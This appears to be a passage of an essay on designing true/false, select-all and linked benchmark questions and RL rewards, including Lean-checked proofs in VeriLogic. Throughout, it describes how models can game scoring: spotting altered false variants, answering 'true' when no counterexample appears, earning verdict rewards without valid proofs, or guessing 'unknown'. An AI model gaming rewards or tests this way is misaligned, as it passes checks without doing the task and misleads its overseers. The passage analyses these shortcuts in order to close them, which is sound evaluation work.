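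Theorems need the same care. DeepTheorem, a dataset of theorems written in ordinary language, includes true and false variants of a theorem. If one variant is the negation of another, the second adds no protection, because a consistent guesser gets either both right or both wrong. A model that always answers "true" passes any set without a false variant. But if exactly two of every four variants are true, a guesser that exploits this has only six combinations to choose from, and its chance of getting all four right rises from 6.25% to 16.7%. And if the false variants tend to contain odd constants or missing conditions, a model can learn to spot the alteration without doing the mathematics.

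Select-all-that-apply questions combine several true-or-false judgements into one item. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, uses this format. With five statements, of which at least one is true, there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess has a 3.2% chance of being right. A model that can judge three of the statements and guesses on the other two has a 25% chance, the same as a blind guess on an ordinary four-option question. The format also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If each statement has a 3% chance of being wrongly labelled, 14% of the five-statement items will have at least one error, and a model that judges every statement correctly will fail those items.

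Programming contests have long grouped yes/no questions. A problem may ask only whether some arrangement is possible, but the program has to answer correctly for every case in a test file. A program that prints random answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a file of twenty cases. A program with a crude rule that is right on 90% of randomly generated cases would pass a file of twenty such cases 12% of the time, so the file should include cases chosen to break likely shortcuts.

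Results from Eltahir and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a model's errors are independent. They grouped four-option questions from RACE, a collection of reading comprehension exams, into sets of four. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 96.3% of the questions right, so independent errors would give it all four in a set 86.0% of the time. It actually did so 86.3% of the time. Gemma 4 26B got all four right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% if its errors were independent. The errors look close to independent, though there were only 95 sets.

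A blind guesser would get all four questions right in 0.4% of the sets. But Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 67.4% of the questions correctly without the passage. If those successes were also independent, it would pass about 21% of the sets. Linking reduces the guess rate the items already have, so it works much better on items without cues.

Strict scoring can also make models impossible to compare, because several may score zero. In the hardest version of the test, a model had to assign an answer to every question in a group that had one in the list and decline every question whose answer the researchers had removed. The best model did this for 30% of the groups, and five of the eleven models never did.

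In reinforcement learning, linking questions so that a rollout earns a reward only if every answer is correct reduces the number of updates caused by lucky guesses. With groups of eight rollouts, blind guessing produces mixed rewards in 99% of groups for a single yes/no question, 40% for four linked questions and 3% for eight linked questions. But a rollout with sound reasoning and one mistake also earns nothing.

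### Asking for something a program can check

Another fix is to ask for a witness, an object that proves the short answer. For example, the expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A model asked whether this holds for all whole numbers could guess "no". If it must also name a counterexample, it might give n = 40, and a program can confirm that the result, 1681, is 41 × 41.

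A model can still find a counterexample to this claim by luck, because counterexamples are common among larger numbers and a big number picked at random has a fair chance of being one. But unlike a lucky "no", a lucky counterexample proves that the claim is false.

Many witnesses can prove only part of what a correct answer requires. A counterexample can support "false" but not "true", so a model could answer "true" whenever it fails to find one and be right about every true statement. In the scheduling puzzle, where rewarding the schedule worked better than rewarding its length, a list of three activities that don't overlap proves only that three are possible. To rule out four, a program still needs the maximum number.

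Balepur and colleagues suggest a looser kind of evidence, in which the model chooses an option and explains why it is right. This works in any subject, but no simple program can check an explanation in ordinary language, and using a language model to grade it reintroduces that grader's errors.

### Rewarding checked proofs

For logic problems, a formal proof can support "true" as well as "false". In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems that list premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model argues for each verdict in turn, then gives its own. The argument for "true" can include a proof of the statement, and the argument for "false" a proof of its negation. Both proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

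The whole response earns a reward for the right verdict and the right format. Each of the three arguments also earns its own reward, based on whether it correctly accepts or rejects its verdict, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether it agrees with the final answer. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the advantage from each argument's reward applies only to the text of that argument. So a right verdict after a failed proof no longer reinforces the proof as much as the verdict.

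The complete system averaged 96.5% on six logic benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 92.7% for ordinary GRPO on the same formalised problems. Results for the separate parts show that little of this gain came from rewarding proofs.

| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.70% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.00% |
| Translated, trained on random rewards | 91.94% |
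| Translated, trained on the verdict and format | 92.70% |
| Translated, trained on the arguments and proofs as well | 93.67% |
| The same, plus repairs to failed proofs during the test | 96.53% |

Translation helped most. The repairs, in which the model sees Lean's error messages and gets up to three more tries, added another 2.9 points. The rewards for arguments and proofs added about one point. The reward for correct verdicts beat random rewards by only 0.76 points, about 13 of the 1,700 test questions, which could easily be noise.

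There is better evidence that each reward needs to be applied to the right part of the response. Accuracy fell to 90.76%, below that of ordinary GRPO, when Chen and colleagues applied each argument's advantage to the whole response, and to 72.75% when they swapped the advantages for "true" and "false".

The benchmark score still counts only the verdict, so a model can earn the point without a valid proof. After the repairs, the proof success rate was 76.4%, well below the accuracy on verdicts. A proof also certifies only the Lean version of a problem, which may differ in meaning from the original text.

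An answer of "unknown" has no proof to reward, because it means that neither the statement nor its negation follows from the premises. A failed proof doesn't show this, since the model may have missed a valid one. If failed proofs of the statement and its negation counted as evidence for "unknown", a model could earn the reward by writing bad proofs. Chen and colleagues therefore reward the argument for "unknown" only for matching the label and the final answer, so a model can still earn this reward by guessing.

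The way they selected problems makes a guess of "unknown" right more often than it should be. They kept a problem whose answer was true or false only if they had a proof that Lean accepted, so any that were too hard for their proof-writing tools are missing. A model that can't find a proof either way therefore has good reason to answer "unknown", even if it can't explain why the premises are insufficient.

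Simple logic problems allow a witness for "unknown", although *VeriLogic* doesn't use one. Suppose the premises are that every poet is tired and that Ada is a poet or a pilot, and the question is whether Ada is tired. In one possible world Ada is a tired poet, and in another she is a pilot who isn't tired. Both worlds satisfy the premises, so neither "yes" nor "no" follows from them, and a program could check this by testing each premise in each world. For more complex premises, the only worlds that would show the answer is unknown may be infinite, and a program can't check those by listing everything in them.
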